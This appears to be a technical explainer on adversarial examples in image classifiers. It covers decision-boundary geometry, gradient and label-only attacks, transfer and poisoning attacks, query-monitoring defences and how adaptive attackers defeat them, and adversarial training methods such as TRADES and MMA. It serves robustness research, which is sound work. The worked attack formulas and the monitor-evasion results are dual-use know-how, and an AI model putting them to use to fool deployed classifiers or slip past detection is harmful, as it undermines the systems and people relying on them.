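Image classifiers also make mistakes when random noise is large enough, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that these mistakes and adversarial examples have the same origin. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the system misclassifies. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the clean image is

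d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share μ of the curve lies. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a 3,072-value image is 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far. This fits with the results of Sutton's group, whose random changes were at most ten times as long as the attack.

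Ford and colleagues compared this formula with the results of attacks on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the attacks found errors at about the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries somewhat farther away than predicted. When noise with a typical length of 31.4 was added to a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were labelled "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away from the original photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong label can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

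Whatever the boundary's shape, a theorem shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate on the noisy copies, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. Moving the boundary beyond this limit for typical noisy images requires reducing the error rate in noise. The explanation therefore predicts that methods that push boundaries away also reduce errors in noise, and Ford and colleagues confirmed this for adversarial training. Given how often networks fail on noisy images, their result makes the closeness of adversarial examples unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why networks fail on noisy images.

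### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

A boundary can also be close because the system has learned a real pattern in the data. Suppose each of the 3,072 values averages 0.01 above some midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, and varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single value is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But for cats, the sum of all the deviations from the midpoint averages 30.7, with a standard deviation of 13.9, so its sign gives the right answer 98.7% of the time. If an attacker lowers every value by 8/255, the average deviation falls from +0.01 to about −0.02, and practically every cat is misclassified as a dog.

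*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image datasets are full of useful but fragile features. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and fragile if it is useful but not robust. Training only for accuracy does not distinguish between robust and fragile features.

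"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which training images were each altered slightly so that an ordinary network gave them a different, chosen label. Each altered image was then stored under that wrong label, so a picture that people see as a dog might go into the new training set as a cat. A fresh network trained on this set, which looks completely mislabelled to a person, classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really do help to identify cats. This also explains why an attack designed against one network often works on another, since both are likely to have learned the same fragile patterns.

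Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mainly preserved the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that this robustness fell quickly as the allowed perturbation grew. At 3/255 in ℓ∞, robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for training on the original images. At 8/255, it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

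*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. According to Crawford and colleagues, the paper also took the gap in robustness as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a model robust. Crawford's team disagrees because most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 on their own retrained network still exploited fragile patterns. Ordinary training had apparently learned such patterns again from the cleaned images.

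### Measuring the boundary

The explanations predict different shapes for the boundary around an image. Paiton and colleagues measured that shape around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that crossed a boundary. They then repeated the search, each time allowing only changes perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions.

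They did this for two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, one trained normally and the other adversarially. The table gives the share of the 100 images that had a boundary within a given ℓ₂ distance, calculated from the accuracies in the paper. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image, alters each colour value by about one step out of 255.

| ℓ₂ distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
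|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

Paiton and colleagues conclude that ordinary images are close to the boundary across large, continuous regions. For each image, they tried 100 random mixtures of the directions in which an attack had found a close crossing. If errors sat in isolated pockets, or if thin spikes of the boundary reached towards the images, the boundary should be much farther away in most of these mixtures. Instead, the distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. For a minority of images, the boundary was much farther away between the directions found, but the overall result is good evidence against both pockets and spikes.

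The measurements still cover only 50 of the 3,072 directions, less than 2%. The team could also report a distance only where it met a boundary before any pixel value left its valid range, which happened in at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one.

The number of perpendicular adversarial directions is also evidence against strictly linear boundaries. A linear classifier with ten classes has ten lists of weights, and the differences between them span at most nine dimensions. Moving at right angles to all nine leaves every score gap unchanged, so it never reaches a boundary. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, such a classifier could have at most nine of these directions, but Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image. The boundaries around an image must therefore bend, even if a linear approximation is good enough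 to find the nearest crossing.

The team's curvature measurements, which covered ten directions per image, support this. The boundary curved more in the directions the attack found than in random ones, and adversarial training also flattened it more in the attack's directions.

The training method affected the distance from inputs to the decision boundary much more than the network's design did. After ordinary training, the distances were almost the same for ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, a larger network with higher accuracy under attack. After adversarial training, the larger network's boundaries were farther away, but by much less than the gap between the two kinds of training. The comparison covers only two related designs, and the curvature check on the larger network used only ten images. On the simpler digit images, five training runs from different random starting points gave similar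 results.

Adversarial training also changed which wrong labels lay close to an image. These labels became more varied for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50, but for only six in the larger network.

### How the boundary gets there

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, during training. They estimated it with an attack that looks for very small changes, so the true distances may be shorter. In a network learning to recognise clothing, the average margin rose sharply after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Other networks and datasets gave similar results. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and also moved closer as training continued.

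Overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause, because the margin shrank even while test error was falling, and it was about the same for test images as for training images. The networks also don't seem to have lacked the capacity for a wider margin, since the same designs kept a much larger one under adversarial training. Useless tilt caused by accidents in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tilt that improves accuracy fits the results well, and so do fragile features, which are hard to tell apart from it. If images vary little in a direction that still helps to predict the class, that direction is a fragile feature, and a boundary that relies on it has to tilt that way.

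A classifier can become more accurate while its decision boundary becomes smaller overall. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates the boundary's size by sampling random points and using a quick attack to find what share of them lie within a small distance of it. If that distance is small enough, the share is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional equivalent of area. The researchers sampled the whole input space, the surroundings of the training images and the region between classes, and varied how much of the network they randomly switched off during training.

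In convolutional networks, which are designed for images, smaller decision boundaries were associated with higher accuracy. In fully connected networks, whose structure does not reflect how pixels are arranged, the relationship varied from task to task. The study did not test resistance to attack, and a boundary's size is a poor guide to its distance from the data. For example, a plane through the middle of a ball has the same area inside the ball however it is tilted, but some tilts bring it much closer to the data.

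It is still partly unclear whether the nearest boundaries reflect real patterns or quirks of a particular network. To tell the two apart, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and then showed the altered image to four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the average output of the four also changes a lot, the attack has probably altered a pattern that all the networks learned. If it hardly changes, the attack has found a quirk of the first network, which they call a bug. There is probably a continuum between the two.

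By the loosest of three thresholds, the share of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that exploited bugs fell from 64% at a budget of 1/255 to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs were also unstable. When the researchers deliberately created examples that did not fool the other networks and then applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of them returned to the correct label. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Fragile patterns thus explain nearly all successful attacks at the usual test budget of 8/255, while the smallest attacks often exploit bugs instead.

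Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions that still work when the network's weights change slightly, reduced only one of the two weaknesses. The share of bugs at 1/255 fell from 64% to 28%, but the average ℓ₂ change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. In Paiton's ordinary network, 98% of the images had a boundary within 0.25, which is less than 0.38. Many of the nearest boundaries may therefore be quirks of the individual network, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different networks and attacks.

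## How do attackers find and cross a boundary?

Researchers obtained most of the boundary distances in the previous section by attacking a network and measuring how far the input had to move. Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can see. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient of its scores and follow it to the boundary, while one who sees only the final label has to find the boundary by trial and error.

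### With full access to the model

The quickest attack is the single gradient step that Goodfellow's group introduced. The attacker takes the training loss J, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Every pixel value then moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J(x, y))

This is the aligned change from the earlier example with 3,072 values, with the network's gradient in place of the fixed weights. For a linear score, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit moves the score further. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that is right at the start of the step can be wrong by the end. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) found that on some datasets, even a very large step failed to fool the network on some of the images.

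Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves any pixel more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to that limit, which is the "projection". Different starting points can lead to different errors, so evaluators usually repeat the attack from several random points within ε of the original image. For example, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used five random starts and up to 100 steps.

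PGD looks for an error within a fixed budget. DeepFool instead estimates the distance to the nearest error. It treats the boundary as flat, steps straight to where the flat boundary would be, and repeats the calculation from there. For two options with a score difference f, each step is

r = −f(x) ÷ ‖∇f(x)‖² × ∇f(x)

Suppose that f(x) = x₁² + 2x₂ − 4, that the system picks option A when f is positive, and that the input is (2, 2). The score there is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. The gradient is (2x₁, 2), or (4, 2) at this input, and its squared length is 16 + 4 = 20. The first step is therefore

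r = −(4/20) × (4, 2) = (−0.8, −0.4)

This step is 0.89 long and leads to (1.2, 1.6). If the boundary were straight, the score would now be zero, but it is still 0.64 because the gradient shrank along the way. A second step leads to (1.04, 1.47), where the score is 0.02, and a third ends almost on the boundary, 1.10 from the original input. In this example the steps approach the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lengthen the total change by 2%, which is enough here to make the score negative.

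The nearest boundary point is (1.18, 1.30), at a distance of 1.08. DeepFool's path is slightly too long because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, which may not be the shortest route from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee the smallest change. With more than two options, the attacker estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival option and steps towards the nearest boundary.

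On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ₂ norm, compared with 12% for the single gradient step. Judging the network by the single step would therefore overestimate its margin about fivefold. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because the single step changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits an ℓ∞ limit but makes the change larger than necessary in ℓ₂.

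### With only the final decision

Many services return a label but no scores or gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that attackers need only the label to fool a model. Its Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. In each round, the attacker takes a small random step at a constant distance from the original image, then a small step towards it. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise tries another step. The image therefore moves along the boundary and gradually gets closer to the original.

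The algorithm also uses the answers to estimate how flat the boundary is. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the algorithm shortens them.

On an ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack typically found changes only about 15% longer than DeepFool's. But it ran the network about 1.2 million times per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 runs and 37 gradient computations. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier.

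Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by also using the information in failed steps. Their method, HopSkipJump, first locates the boundary by binary search. The attacker starts with the original image and a wrongly labelled one, and queries the image halfway between them. If that image is also wrongly labelled, the search continues in the half nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. If the two starting images are 10 units apart, ten queries narrow the position of a crossing to an interval about 0.01 units wide.

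The attacker then needs to find which way the boundary faces. In the earlier linear system, with its boundary at 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, suppose a binary search has led to the boundary point (3, −1). The attacker, who can see which option the system chooses but not the score, tries a tiny step in each of four directions. Steps left or down produce option B, and steps right or up produce option A. Adding the steps that produced B and subtracting those that produced A gives a diagonal direction, down and to the left, which is 8° from the direction in which the score falls fastest.

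Images have far more directions to test. HopSkipJump starts with 100 random directions and uses more in later rounds. With 100 directions in 3,072 dimensions, the estimate would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true direction, where 1 means perfect alignment, but a single random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.02. The attacker moves the image along the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong region, and then searches back towards the original for a closer boundary point.

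The table gives the median ℓ₂ distance between the original and the altered image in Chen and colleagues' tests on two ResNets, where any wrong label counted as a success.

| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
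| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance for such targeted attacks was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

Later methods needed fewer queries. Some rely on the boundary being nearly flat, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains in its overview of the field. Low curvature therefore has a drawback for defenders, because a flat boundary is easier to map from a few queries. Others simplify the search by changing every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose whether each value goes up or down.

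*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a better starting direction, derived from the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about three times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, the attack fooled an ImageNet network on 66% of images within 100 queries and 97.5% within 1,000.

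In the same tests, HopSkipJump had success rates of only 15% and 20.5%, and it was still at 21% after 5,000 queries. These rates are hard to reconcile with the original results on the same type of network, where HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version had a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, well inside a budget of 0.05. The new attack therefore probably improves on HopSkipJump by less than the comparison suggests, but its success rates are still striking.

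Targeted attacks have also improved. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker one example image of the desired class and used varied copies of it to find promising directions. The attack forced the chosen label on 81% of CIFAR-10 images within 5,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, compared with 52% for HopSkipJump. Its success rate fell to 5.7% against an adversarially trained network of the same design. The attack uses neither gradients nor scores, so adversarial training can't have stopped it by making them uninformative. The boundaries were probably farther from the images, although 5,000 failed queries don't prove it.

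### Attacks that transfer

An attacker may not need to query the target while preparing an attack, because an image altered to fool one model often fools another. Biggio and Roli describe the usual approach, which is to collect data similar to the target's training data, train a substitute model on it, and attack the substitute, to which the attacker has full access. If the target answers queries, the attacker can use its answers to label the substitute's training data.

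Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, measured how often images altered to fool one ImageNet network also fooled others. Images altered with a standard gradient method fooled each of five other networks between 41% and 51% of the time. The researchers then computed gradients at the first network's decision boundary. They moved the image in random directions until it reached the boundary, did this 20 times, and averaged the gradients at those points. Combining this with the standard method raised the success rates to between 84% and 89%.

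Zeng and colleagues say they tried boundary points because earlier research had found that different models' boundaries lie close together. For one pair of networks, the average cosine between their gradients was 0.016 at the original image and 0.023 with the boundary method. Both numbers are small, but in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions even weak agreement can add up to a large effect on the score. Using the boundary gradients also nearly halved the average distance an image had to move to cross the second network's boundary, from about 40 brightness steps to 21.

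The shared boundaries are consistent with the finding by Ilyas's group that networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. Because models share boundaries, keeping one secret gives limited protection. Training a model on adversarial examples made against several other models can block many transferred attacks, but doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who searches the model's own boundary directly. Attacks also transfer less reliably outside the laboratory, as the low success rates of altered signs against commercial cars showed.

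### Moving the boundary by poisoning

These attacks all move the input, whereas a poisoning attack moves the boundary by changing the training data. Suppose a simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between the average values of two classes. If class A averages 2 and class B averages 8, the boundary is at 5. An attacker who adds ten examples with the value 20 to the 90 genuine examples of class A raises that class's average to 3.8 and moves the boundary to 5.9. The classifier now labels unaltered inputs between 5 and 5.9 as A instead of B. As Biggio and Roli explain, an attacker may want to make the system unreliable for everyone or to let particular inputs through while it otherwise works normally.

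### What a failed attack shows

Researchers also use attacks to measure robustness. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and counts an image towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, which makes results comparable and prevents researchers from testing their own defence with a weak attack. One of the four, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores, so it can find errors even where gradients are misleading.

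The standard version of AutoAttack suits models that always give the same answer to the same input. Habibi and colleagues studied a network whose internal state starts at random, so its gradient varies from run to run. They used a randomised version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 runs, and measured a robust accuracy of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is surprising because the network had no adversarial training. They ran further tests to check whether the attacks were failing for some other reason, including PGD with more steps, attacks without gradients and attacks transferred from another network. They warn against comparing the figure directly with leaderboard scores for non-random models.

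Such checks are necessary because a failed attack is weaker evidence about the margin than a successful one. If an attack succeeds with a change of length 0.3, the margin is at most 0.3. If it fails at every length up to 0.3, the margin may still be 0.1, because the attacker may have searched in the wrong directions, stopped too early or followed a useless gradient.

Defensive distillation shows how misleading a failed attack can be. The defender trains one network on the probabilities that another produces, and during training divides the scores by a constant before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The defender leaves out the division after training, so the scores are much larger. Larger scores don't move the boundary, as in the earlier example where all the weights grew tenfold, but they push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes.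 The success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, then returned to almost 100% when attackers used the gradients of the raw scores.

Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks with the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. The single gradient step failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still found errors. For handwritten digits, these errors were only about 8% farther from the original images than in ordinary networks, and for CIFAR-10 they were about 50% farther.

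### Detecting the search

Attackers who use queries to search for a boundary submit many similar images, and a defender who keeps a record of queries can look for this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the process of generating adversarial examples instead of judging each image on its own. A later system, Blacklight, stores fingerprints of small parts of every image it receives. It rejects a new image if too many of its fingerprints match those of an earlier image, even one from a different account. Defenders can also limit the number of queries per user, or withhold scores so that attackers must work from labels alone.

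Another approach is to flag accounts that submit many images whose two highest probabilities are nearly equal, since those images are close to a boundary. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and that an attacker whose queries are already near the boundary is probably close to success. Honest users may also submit ambiguous images, so a single near-tie is weak evidence of an attack.

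Query monitoring had excellent early results but later failed against attackers who adapted their queries to the monitor's reactions. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four monitors, including Blacklight, against such attackers. Adapting raised the success rate of the best attacks from close to 0% to almost 100%. Making Blacklight stricter increased its false alarms on ordinary images from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adaptive attack tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

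Better settings alone can't remove the conflict between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of these monitors. Similar images can also come from innocent sources, such as a fixed security camera that sends nearly the same picture again and again.

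Lee and colleagues try to distinguish attacks from harmless queries by tracking how the model's confidence changes over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence values tend to follow a trend, while those for harmless images should vary independently. Their monitor groups similar images, then tests each group for a trend. The table shows average results over five attacks, with harmless queries that included many camera stills.

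| Monitor | CIFAR-10: attacks detected | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attacks detected | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The camera stills are the main reason Blacklight's false-alarm rates are far higher here than the 0.2% in Feng's study. Lee and colleagues also report that their monitor withstands the adaptive attack from Feng's study. But Feng's group designed that attack to get past similarity checks, and did so before the test for trends existed, so an attack that also targets the new test might do better.

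Attacks that need fewer queries are harder to detect in time. The new monitor identified attacks on ImageNet within 45 queries on average. With a limit of 1,000 queries, half of the successful attacks that Liu and colleagues ran on an ImageNet network needed 36 or fewer. A monitor that needs dozens of queries may therefore detect such an attack too late, although the two groups used different test conditions and Lee's group did not test this attack. An attacker who prepares an image on a substitute model may submit only one query, which leaves no sequence to detect. The 2019 proposal therefore combined query monitoring with a separate defence against transferred attacks.

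## How can training move boundaries away from the data?

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, and the usual loss depends on the score gap, not on the distance to the boundary. Suppose there are two options, and s is the score of the correct one minus the score of the other. The standard loss, called cross-entropy, is then

loss = ln(1 + e^(−s))

As s grows, this loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^s), which determines how strongly an example affects the weights. The rate is 0.5 for an input on the boundary and 0.0003 for an input with a score gap of 8. An example that is classified correctly with a large score gap therefore has almost no further influence on the boundary. Training can also reduce the loss by scaling up all the weights, which widens every score gap but, as in the earlier linear example, does not move the boundary.

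Ordinary training can still widen the margin after the network labels every training example correctly, but very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) prove this in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* for a tiny network with two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each example. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost every choice of starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t). Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.2 from 0 after 1,000 steps, it is still about 0.1 away after a million and 0.05 away after a trillion.

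In simulations with standard starting weights, progress was often slower still. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to do better, but they have not proved this. Their view is consistent with measurements by Mickisch's group, in which the margins of image networks shrank during most of training.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the worst version of it that an attacker could make. It looks for the weights θ that solve

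minimise over θ: the average over all examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. Goodfellow's group used a single gradient step as the attack, but Elsayed and colleagues note that networks trained this way often remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. The usual version today, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses PGD, a multi-step attack.

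In each training step, the program takes a batch of perhaps 128 images and alters them all to attack the current network, typically with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It computes the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. It then discards the altered images, because the next step has to attack a slightly different network.

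The linear example shows why this works. The score was s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the input (3, 1) had the correct label A and a score of 8. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 moves the input to (2, 0), where the score is only 1. There, the example's pull on the weights is 0.27 instead of 0.0003. With a learning rate, which scales each adjustment, of 0.1, one training step on (2, 0) changes the score to 3.054x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.973. This increases the ℓ∞ margin of the original input from 1.143 to 1.161. A step on the unaltered input would have increased it by only 0.00003.

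Adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained with the method of Madry's group had 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy under 20 PGD steps with perturbations of about 8/255. Five other defences made gradients useless to the attacker, and none kept more than 15% robust accuracy once attackers worked around this.

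The method uses the same budget for every image, which can defeat its purpose. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the budget is no larger than an image's margin, reducing the worst-case loss raises a lower limit on that margin. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper limit, and the margin may shrink. For example, suppose an image is 0.1 from the boundary and the budget is 1. The attack moves the image far past the boundary, and an update may reduce the network's confidence in the wrong answer there without moving the boundary away from the original image.

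Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an extreme budget of 24/255, and its accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the data, the network reached a clean accuracy of 58.4% and a robust accuracy of 41.1% at 8/255.

### TRADES and the two kinds of error

Zhang's group designed a method called TRADES, which starts from a simple way of counting errors. An input counts as a robust error if any change within the budget, including no change at all, gives the wrong label. Every robust error belongs to exactly one of two groups. Either the system gets the unaltered input wrong, which is a natural error, or it gets the input right but has a boundary within ε of it, which is a boundary error. Therefore

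robust error = natural error + boundary error

For example, ten inputs might lie on a line, with five from class B at 1, 2, 6, 6.2 and 6.4, and five from class A at 6.8, 7, 7.2, 9 and 10. The system classifies inputs above a threshold as A and inputs below it as B. An attacker can shift any input by up to 1.

| Threshold | Natural errors | Boundary errors | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
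| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the threshold at 6.6, every label is right, but six inputs are less than 1 away from it. With the threshold at 4, the system mislabels three members of class B, but every input it labels correctly is at least 2 away. The most accurate boundary is therefore not the most robust one. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the correct label alternates along a line at intervals of length ε. An attacker can fool a perfectly accurate classifier on every input, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

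TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × [ the maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) stands for the network's probabilities for the original input and f(x′) for those of an altered version. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises any difference between the two sets of probabilities, which pushes the boundary away from the input. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, balances the two terms. The second term does not use the correct label, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images.

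A larger β raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the gains in robustness shrink as β grows. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it further to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points.

With a larger network and a β of 6, TRADES reached a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%. The robust accuracy was almost ten percentage points higher than that of the adversarially trained network in the same comparison. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which rival teams' attacks had to find the smallest change that would fool each entry. On average, fooling the winning entry took changes 11.4% larger than fooling the runner-up.

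Later tests found a smaller lead for TRADES over adversarial training. Ding and colleagues attacked the published TRADES model many times per image, including with changes designed against other models, and measured a robust accuracy of 52.9%. Xu, Sun and colleagues trained networks of the same design with both methods in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Under AutoAttack, TRADES scored 54.3% and adversarial training 53.2%. So part of the original lead probably came from how the older adversarially trained network was trained.

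Such corrections are common for results from this period. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of the field, Talluri (2026) notes that the AutoAttack paper re-tested more than 50 defences and robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Talluri also cites evidence that some TRADES settings produce misleading gradients.

### Training on the margin itself

Adversarial training and TRADES widen margins indirectly, by reducing a loss on altered images. Elsayed's group put the distance into the loss. For each training image and each wrong option, the penalty is

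penalty = max(0, γ − d)

where γ is the desired margin and d is the distance to the boundary with that option, estimated with the linear formula from the first section. The distance counts as negative if the image is on the wrong side. In the linear example, the input at a distance of 1.6 has a penalty of 0.4 if γ is 2, and an input 0.5 beyond the boundary has a penalty of 2.5. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change either penalty, so training can't reduce this loss by inflating the scores.

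In some of the tests, training with this loss took only 20% to 60% longer than ordinary training. On ImageNet, accuracy under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.1 rose from 33% to 44%. The loss also raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4% on a set of handwritten digits when 80% of the training labels were wrong.

The results on attacks are weak evidence of a wider margin, because Elsayed and colleagues tested only attacks that take a single gradient step or repeat it. Ding's group wrote that methods of this kind had not yet achieved strong robustness. The likely reason is that the linear formula is only approximate for deep networks.

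MMA training, which Ding's group proposed, trains on images at the decision boundary. For each correctly classified image, the program runs a PGD attack and then uses binary search to find where along that direction the predicted label changes. It trains on the perturbed image at that point and stores the distance as the starting perturbation budget for the next attack on the same image. Each image therefore has its own budget, which grows as the boundary moves away. The program stops moving the boundary away from an image once the distance exceeds a set limit, and it trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way.

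Ding and colleagues prove that a suitably small step that lowers the loss at the nearest boundary point increases the margin. In practice, the search finds only an approximate nearest point, but MMA training still left fewer images very close to the boundary. Of the 500 CIFAR-10 training images they tracked, 20.4% had a margin below 0.05 at the end of MMA training, compared with 37.8% for adversarial training with an ℓ₂ budget of 2.5.

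In tests with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, MMA training and adversarial training performed about equally well, with robust accuracies of 47.2% and 46.5%. At 16/255, MMA training had a robust accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 12.3% for adversarial training, and their clean accuracies were almost the same.

### When one margin grows at another's expense

Pushing a boundary away from one point can bring it nearer to another. In the example with ten inputs, moving the threshold from 6.6 to 6.5 increases the margin of the input at 6.8 from 0.2 to 0.3 but reduces the margin of the input at 6.4 from 0.2 to 0.1. A network's boundary can bend away from both points. But the network uses the same weights for every image, so adjusting them for one image also moves the parts of the boundary near other images.

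Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin grows during training:

speed = (rate at which the update raises the score gap at x̂) ÷ ‖gradient of the score gap at x̂‖

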